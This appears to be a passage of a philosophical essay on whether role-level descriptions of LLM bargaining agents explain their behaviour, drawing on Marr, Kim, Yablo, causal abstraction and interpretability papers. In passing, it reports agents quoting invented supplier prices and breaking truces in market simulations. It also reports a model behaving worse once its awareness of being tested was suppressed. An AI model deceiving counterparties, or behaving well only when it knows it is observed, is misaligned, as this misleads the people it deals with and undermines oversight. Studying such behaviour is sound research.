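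Some rules also apply to a model's actions without ever appearing in its input. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a United States law of 1958 that bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. The law applied to the contract from the start, but it affected what the agents wrote only when somebody mentioned it. (They may also have met the law in training, but if so, neither of them brought it up.)

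Rules are convenient for mechanistic experiments because they arrive as text, so a researcher can change one phrase and leave everything else alone. In the Cournot market, for example, the notice could state a penalty of 1% of profits instead of 100%, with the same advice to diversify. If the firm's output stayed the same, the firm would probably be following the advice and ignoring the size of the fine. If its output changed, the researcher could patch the activations at the penalty figure to find which components carry the figure's effect.

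The naming game might be an even better place to start. Llama 3.1's weights are public, the prompt asks for the letter before any reasoning, and the difference to explain is a single comparison, 84.8% against 45.1%. A researcher could look for the components that make the agent readier to switch to M than to Q, and then disable them. If that made the two percentages equal, so that $a$ equalled $b$ in the simplified calculation, the drift towards M should disappear. The researcher could then build groups from the altered agents and count how many settle on each letter. About as many should settle on Q as on M, although the result of any one run would still depend on which agents happened to meet.

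## Is a role-level description an explanation, or a summary of the mechanism?

A role-level description leaves out attention heads and features. For example, it might say that an agent turned down £45 for a bicycle because it was selling for Anna, who had told it to take no less than £50. From that sentence, a reader can predict a good deal about what the agent will write next, and the sentence could be equally true of an agent that runs on a different network. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence explains the refusal in its own right or only summarizes the mechanism, in which case someone who knew the mechanism wouldn't need it.

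### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information.

- The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
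- The *implementation* level covers how physical parts carry out those steps.

Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices, rather than combining them in some other way, because addition fits what shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, and two piles of shopping should cost the same whether the customer pays for them together or separately. A register can add by various procedures, on metal wheels or on a chip, but those details don't explain why shops want the sum.

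The same scheme fits the agent selling Anna's bicycle. At the computational level, it accepts offers that reach Anna's limit, because she would rather keep the bicycle than sell it for less. At the algorithmic level, the network might subtract the limit from the offer and check the sign, or it might compare the two numbers digit by digit. The implementation level consists of matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply Marr's levels to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level in formal terms but still don't understand the networks.

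A role-level description belongs mostly to Marr's top level. As the cash register shows, a description at that level can refer to customs outside the machine. But an engineer designed the register to add, whereas nobody designed Anna's agent to follow the acceptance rule. The agent may follow another rule that usually gives the same answers, such as accepting whenever the buyer sounds ready to leave, so the top-level description of it is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

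### If the network suffices, what is left for the role to cause?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that seems to leave roles with nothing to do. He set it out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), and philosophers call it the *exclusion argument*. Kim was writing about mental states such as wanting a drink, but the argument carries over to Anna's agent:

1. The weights and the current activations are enough to fix how likely the agent is to write "Done".
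2. If something has one sufficient cause, it does not have a second, separate one at the same time, except in rare coincidences such as two bullets hitting the same victim at once.
3. Acting as a seller is not identical to any state of this network, because other networks can act as sellers too.
4. Therefore, acting as a seller does not cause the agent to write "Done".

Kim thought a higher-level property could keep its causal power if we could reduce it, that is, show that in a given system it is nothing more than the physical state that does its job. Applying this to roles gives a strict version of the summary view, in which "acting as a seller" in a given network refers to whichever activations produce a seller's replies and has no influence beyond theirs.

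Ned Block objected in "Do Causal Powers Drain Away?" (2003) that Kim's argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, if activations take causal power away from roles, then multiplications take it away from attention heads, and electric currents take it away from multiplications. Kim replied that a property that consists in having certain parts in a certain arrangement does not compete with those parts. Attention heads fit that reply, since a head is just a particular set of multiplications. Features fit it less well, because the same feature can be active in many different overall states of a network, much as different networks can act as sellers. A mechanist who dismisses roles on Kim's grounds therefore has to explain why features keep their causal power.

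The argument also concerns only what happens in the network while the agent is writing. The word "role" can refer to that, but it can also refer to the position Anna gave the agent when she asked it to sell her bicycle. That position led somebody to write the prompt, and the prompt then produced the activations, so the position is an earlier cause of the activations and does not compete with them. The position can also differ from the role the network carries out. If an operator loads the buyer's prompt by mistake, the agent will haggle the price down, even though Anna engaged it to sell.

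### A cause of the right size

One reply to Kim is that the network's exact state includes too much detail to be the best candidate for the cause. The argument comes from Stephen Yablo's "Mental Causation" (1992), which describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so redness is a better answer to what caused the pecking. Yablo requires a cause to be *proportional* to its effect, which means it should include what made the difference and nothing else.

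Suppose Anna's limit is £40, a buyer offers £45, and the agent accepts. The agent's activations at that moment also reflect the buyer's spelling, the colour of the bicycle and the tone of the conversation. If the buyer had written "45 quid?" instead of "I can offer £45", many of those activations would have been different, but the agent would presumably still have accepted. The exact activations are therefore like the scarlet, and the fact that the offer reached a seller's limit is like the red.

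James Woodward reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory. He holds that one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. In "Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms" (2008), he argues that we should prefer the level of description at which changes in the cause correspond most closely to changes in the effect. A researcher could test a role-level description by this standard by keeping the role, the limit and the offer fixed, varying everything else across a hundred prompts, and counting the acceptances. If the agent accepts every time, someone who knows the role-level facts can't predict its acceptance any better by also knowing the exact activations. If it accepts £45 from polite buyers and refuses it from curt ones, the role-level facts are only part of the cause.

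Proportionality does not always favour a role-level description. Such a description is too coarse to explain why Opus got more than Haiku for the same folding bike in Project Deal. It is better at explaining why both models advertised the bike, asked for more than they got, and closed a deal.

Mechanists can also use Yablo's point, because a feature is much coarser than a full list of activations. If a direction in the network is strong exactly when the offer reaches the limit, that direction is as proportional to the acceptance as the role-level fact is. The role-level description has an advantage only when the explanation must cover several networks. Someone who sides with Kim can add that proportionality is a good guide to which description is more informative, but that an informative description need not name the cause.

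### Explaining without causing

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept that last point, at least for the sake of argument, and still defend higher-level explanation. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. Some particular molecules broke the glass. The boiling exerted no force of its own, but it made it nearly certain that some molecules would hit the glass hard enough to crack it. In "Program Explanation: A General Perspective" (1990), Jackson and Pettit compare this to a computer program, which ensures that the hardware will do certain things although the hardware produces all the effects, and they say that the boiling *programs for* the crack.

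Suppose two agents running on different networks are both instructed to keep a client's lowest price secret. When a buyer asks for it, one writes "I'd rather not say" and the other writes "Make me an offer". The activations behind the two replies may have little in common, but in each case the agent's position and instructions made it likely that the network would enter some state that leads to an evasive answer. Tracing the first reply through every layer would not by itself show that the second agent would also keep the secret.

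A role-level explanation is false if the role doesn't make the conduct likely in practice. The shopkeeper's role in Vending-Bench may well make haggling with suppliers likely, but it doesn't make lying to them likely, since GPT-5.5 held the same role as Opus 5.5 and quoted real prices.

Training also has to make the link between role and conduct reliable. Instructions to keep a secret produce evasive answers only in networks that companies have trained to follow instructions. A base model might continue the same prompt as a story in which the agent reveals the price. So a program explanation of the agent's silence depends on a further explanation of why training produces networks in which the instruction has this effect.

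For Yablo and Woodward, a fact about a role can be a cause. Jackson and Pettit need only the weaker claim that such a fact guarantees that a cause is present, which Kim's argument does not challenge. All of them make claims about what would happen if the role or the network changed, and researchers can test some of these claims.

### Testing a simple model of bargaining against a network

*Causal abstraction* is a tested match between a simple causal model and a network, in which interventions on the one correspond to interventions on the other. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern worked out a general definition for causal models, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher first guesses which activations $h_V$ hold each variable $V$ of the simple model. Then the researcher runs the network on a base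 prompt $b$, replaces $h_V$ with the activations from a source prompt $s$, and checks whether

$$\text{Network}\big(b;\ h_V \leftarrow h_V(s)\big) = \text{Model}\big(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big).$$

The left side is the network's answer after patching. The right side is the simple model's prediction when its variable is set to its value in the source prompt. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, a term from Geiger and colleagues, is the share of swaps in which the two sides agree.

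Here is an invented case. A seller accepts any offer at or above her limit, and a buyer accepts any offer at or below his. With $r = 1$ for a seller, $r = -1$ for a buyer, $L$ for the limit and $O$ for the offer, the simple model is

$$\text{accept if } r\,(O - L) \ge 0.$$

The base prompt describes a seller with a limit of £40 who is offered £45, and the agent accepts. The researcher patches in the limit from a prompt where it is £50. In a separate run, the researcher keeps the original limit and patches in the role from a prompt about a buyer.

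| What the researcher patches | Role | Limit | Offer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | seller | £40 | £45 | accept |
| the limit | seller | £50 | £45 | refuse |
| the role | buyer | £40 | £45 | refuse |
| the limit and the role | buyer | £50 | £45 | accept |

Without the last row, a network could pass just by refusing whenever patching disturbed it, because refusing matches the two single swaps but not the double one.

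If the network agrees with the simple model in 88 of 100 such swaps, the score is 0.88. With so few swaps, the true rate could be between about 0.80 and 0.93. The average also doesn't show where the simple model fails. Suppose the network agreed with it on all 50 swaps that changed the limit, but on only 38 of the 50 that changed the role. The researcher would then have located the limit well, but the score for the role would be 0.76. In the other 12 swaps, the network might also have picked up the role from somewhere else, such as the word "selling" in an earlier message.

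The score also depends on how many swaps change the predicted answer. If half of them don't, a network whose answers never changed under patching could still score 0.5.

A high score would be better evidence for the role-level description than good predictions on ordinary prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match. A network could answer every unpatched bargaining question correctly through different intermediate steps. It would then probably answer incorrectly when a researcher patched in a new limit where the simple model requires one.

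Even a perfect score would be consistent with several explanations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that experiments on a network identify an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that the available interventions cannot distinguish. One network might subtract the limit from the offer and reverse the sign if the agent is a buyer. Another might compute both the seller's answer and the buyer's answer, then use the role to choose between them. Swapping limits and roles gives the same results for both networks. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to look for activations that hold the difference $O - L$ and patch those.

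Joshi and colleagues also point out a limit on what patching can show. If patching the role changes answers across a hundred prompts, that supports a claim about how the intervention affects answers to similar prompts. Stronger evidence is needed for the counterfactual claim that this agent would have turned down this particular offer if its role had been different.

### Where would one patch "this acceptance binds the owner"?

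The role-level description of a sale contains a variable that the simple model left out, $B$, which is whether Anna owes the buyer a bicycle. $B$ is true if Anna's agent accepted, Anna had authorised it to sell, the bicycle was hers, and the deal was not part of a simulation.

A researcher can change $B$ by patching the network so that the agent refuses. But $B$ can also change while every activation stays the same, as comparing Runs A and D in Project Deal showed. No change to the network's activations would give the agent Anna's authority or take it away.

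The network might contain a direction for "this deal is binding", and patching it might make the agent more careful about what it accepts, but it wouldn't change what Anna owes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends a distinction from the philosophy of mind that helps here. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal pattern that carries it, and the *content* is what the pattern represents. Patching replaces only the vehicle. To change whether the deal is binding, someone has to act outside the network, for instance by withdrawing the agent's authority before the buyer makes an offer.

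The formal definition allows the detailed model to include more than the network. A researcher could build one that includes the network, the other agents, a record of who authorised whom, and the organisers' procedure for handing over goods. $B$ would correspond to something in this larger model. Changing the record of authority should change whether Anna has to hand over the bicycle, and an experiment like Project Deal could test this. The role-level description would then be an abstraction of the whole market.

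Whether a role-level description is an explanation or a summary of the mechanism depends on the part of the description. "Seller", "limit" and "offer" can pass the swap test, and if they do, they both summarise the mechanism and explain the agent's answers. The statement "This acceptance binds the owner" explains why the bicycle changes hands but doesn't summarise anything in the network.

### Can a flexible enough mapping make any network fit?

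Researchers rarely find a variable neatly stored in a few neurons. In practice, they search for a way of re-describing the activations in which it becomes separate. An *alignment map* $\phi$ turns the activations $h$ into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of those coordinates with the ones from another run, and the inverse map turns the result back into activations:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h))\big).$$

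Geiger and colleagues' method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the map $\phi$ so that the patched network agrees with the simple model as often as possible. They restricted $\phi$ to a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test becomes empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network. The assumptions are that:

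- there are at most as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers, which holds for text;
- no two inputs lead to the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some choice of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The bargaining agent shows why this is possible. If every prompt leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the prompt from its trace and compute the role, the limit and the correct answer itself. When mapping back to activations, it can then select ones that make the network give that answer. The patched network would follow the seller's rule perfectly, but the map, rather than the network, would contain the rule.

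Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their simple algorithm checks whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. The two smallest models never learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size in 100% of swaps. These models had learned nothing, so a high score did not require the fifth assumption.

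The experiments are somewhat reassuring about simpler maps. For the largest model, a linear map scored nearly perfectly only at the end of training, and its score rose roughly as the model's ability improved. In a smaller test, where a network judged whether two pairs of inputs were alike, one of the three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to fit that algorithm, since the network seemed to hold the necessary information.

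Researchers can guard against empty matches in several ways, most of which Sutter and colleagues take from an older debate about probes.

- *Restrict the map in advance*, usually to linear ones. This works only if networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so.
- *Use a control.* The researcher trains the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If that network scores 0.85 on the bargaining task, the trained network's 0.88 shows very little.
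- *Charge for complexity.* The researcher reports how the score rises as the map becomes more complicated, or counts the length of the map's description against it.
- *Test on new cases.* The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

The map also needs to be tested on examples whose structure differs from that of the training examples. Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on held-out examples, but random networks still did well because those examples had the same structure as the training set. A researcher studying bargaining could train the map on bicycle sales by private sellers, then test it on lease negotiations with limits stated in words instead of numbers. Sutter and colleagues also note that researchers debating probes never agreed on how to balance accuracy against complexity.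 A score such as 0.88 therefore supports a role-level description only given an assumption about how the network stores roles and limits.

### Which level to study

Mechanists and their critics disagree about how much of this work is worth doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the search for mechanisms by arguing that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. A network that performs well on new inputs has picked up regularities in its training data, and its internal steps turn those regularities into answers. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the model itself, refers to entities that really exist in it, traces a continuous causal chain, and is falsifiable.

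By this definition, "it withheld the price to protect Anna" is not a mechanistic explanation, because it cites a purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not conclude that such explanations are useless. They distinguish the model, which outputs probabilities, from the larger system that sends messages and closes deals, which also includes software for choosing tokens and using tools. Models may think, they write, but "only systems behave". They add that studying the individual agents may not be enough to understand a well-functioning marketplace. On their account, roles belong to a neighbouring science of systems, to which mechanistic interpretability contributes an explanation of the model.

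Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should start with a network's high-level behavior rather than its smallest parts. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what a current model's terabytes of weights do, nobody would have needed such a large model. They also cite disappointing results, including a study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

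Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by identifying and changing patterns that extend across many neurons. These patterns are still inside the network, so the recommendation does not directly support describing models by their roles. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are work of this kind, and many researchers would call it mechanistic, so part of the dispute is about what "mechanistic" means. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compressing a model into a short explanation loses the rare cases where the risks often lie, and this applies to roles too. "It is acting as a seller" is far shorter than any circuit diagram, and it gives little idea of what the agent will do if a buyer offers a guitar instead of money.

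The argument from size is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. Nobody can describe in one paragraph everything a terabyte of weights does, but the simple, one-line model of accepting and refusing could still be accurate for that behaviour.

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers don't have to choose between high-level and low-level explanations. In biology, a mechanism can have parts that are mechanisms themselves, as when a neuron in a brain circuit fires because ion channels open and close. No level is more mechanistic or more real than another, so they consider the charge of reductionism mistaken. They also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. A sparse autoencoder finds more or fewer features depending on its settings, and one feature may split into several. Williams and colleagues suggest that different decompositions may serve different purposes,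 though researchers usually treat this variation as a failure to find the true features.

On their view, roles can be parts of a mechanism. In a market, the parts are buyers, sellers and the payment procedure, and their interactions produce prices. Each seller's agent also has its own mechanism, made up of features and attention heads. Williams and colleagues require a decomposition to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so a role-level description can be convenient and still fail. The pitch of Rowan's agent would have failed as an account of prices, because bargaining style had no detectable effect on them.

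### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers who look inside a network before studying its behavior may not know what they have found. They examine studies that search activations for beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose a probe shows that an agent represents "the seller can't go below fifty" as true. The agent might believe the claim, or it might only *accept* it in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, relying on it for present purposes without believing it. Either state would influence what the agent writes, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to see how the agent's reliance on the claim changes when the stakes or the evidence change.

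They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues warned in 2017 against studying neural circuits without careful study of behaviour. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had applied signals to the whole fish and mapped its responses in detail. After watching the fish catch prey, the researchers realised that whole-body signals mostly resemble communication from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local signals. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

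Friedman and Duede propose varying four things when studying a language model: its weights and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. A role-level description has implications for all four. If Anna's agent really holds that role, it should keep her lowest price secret whether the buyer is rude or charming, whether the conversation has run for two messages or two hundred, and even when it has a tool for sending the buyer a file of its notes. Friedman and Duede do not need to decide whether the model has mental states, and roles raise that question even less than beliefs do.

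Behavioural tests alone could still miss differences between agents. Two agents might keep Anna's price secret in every context that a researcher tried, though one tracks what Anna wants kept private and the other never repeats a number from its instructions. If Anna told them to announce a fixed price, the second would withhold that too. A researcher could think of this test without looking inside the model, but examining the activations might suggest it sooner. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work can contribute in this way, but they deny that it is the largest part of the explanation.

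### Judging explanations by their use

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers have stopped aiming for complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The obstacles it lists include long conversations and tool use, both typical of agents that bargain. The team now measures progress by *proxy tasks*, which have objective results and stand in for a larger goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on this change, Nanda takes his main example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

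When Anthropic used a steering vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%. This did not require a detailed understanding of how the model recognised a test. According to the DeepMind team, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoders.

Someone who holds this view would care little whether a role-level description is "really" an explanation. One of the team's suggested proxy tasks is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, and a researcher could set that task for the simulated shops. If the researcher predicted from a description of the role that adding "you are a licensed trader and must quote real prices" would end the false quotes, and it did, the description would have proved useful. The team also advises trying simple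 methods such as prompting before complex ones, which would often mean starting with the role-level description.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanations by the decisions they make possible, which differ from person to person. A developer who wants to remove a fault needs to know which components cause it, while a policymaker needs a summary of how the whole system behaves. By that standard, the company that wants its sales agents to admit to oil leaks may need an explanation in terms of features, while a regulator deciding who is liable for a hidden leak may need only a description of the role and its duties. The paper also cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did, but it maintains that nobody can fully establish a model's aims without looking inside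 it.

Usefulness is an imperfect standard, because something that works in current tests may fail in a future market. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could pass a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that it takes causal analysis to show when a success should carry over to new cases. The sentence about licensed traders may have worked because the model connects the role with a duty, in which case it should also stop the model from lying to customers. But if it worked because the words "real prices" appeared in the prompt, it would stop false quotes and little else. Finding out which explanation is right requires asking the question that the pragmatist set aside. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be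 useful for.

### Models as social technologies

All these positions treat the model as something that might hold a role, but in "Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is misleading to think of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a good, and a large model similarly condenses an enormous body of human text and lets people recombine it.

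On this view, a model is more like a market than like a seller in it. When Opus 5.5 invented a supplier's quote, it drew on a pattern in the writing of many human traders, and part of the explanation lies with those traders and with the people who put the model in charge of a shop. Roles still matter, but people and organisations hold them. Asking what the seller's role does inside the network would be a little like asking what the civil service believes, which can be useful shorthand as long as nobody expects to find a single believer.

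The comparison between language models and social technologies such as markets works best for a model that answers questions from what it has read. It is harder to apply to an agent that has spent months of simulated time adjusting prices, keeping notes, emailing other agents and breaking truces, after training that may have rewarded it for results. Markets do not communicate with each other in this way. But something can be a social technology and also hold a position in an institution. A company, for example, pools what many people know, and it can also be the seller of a bicycle.
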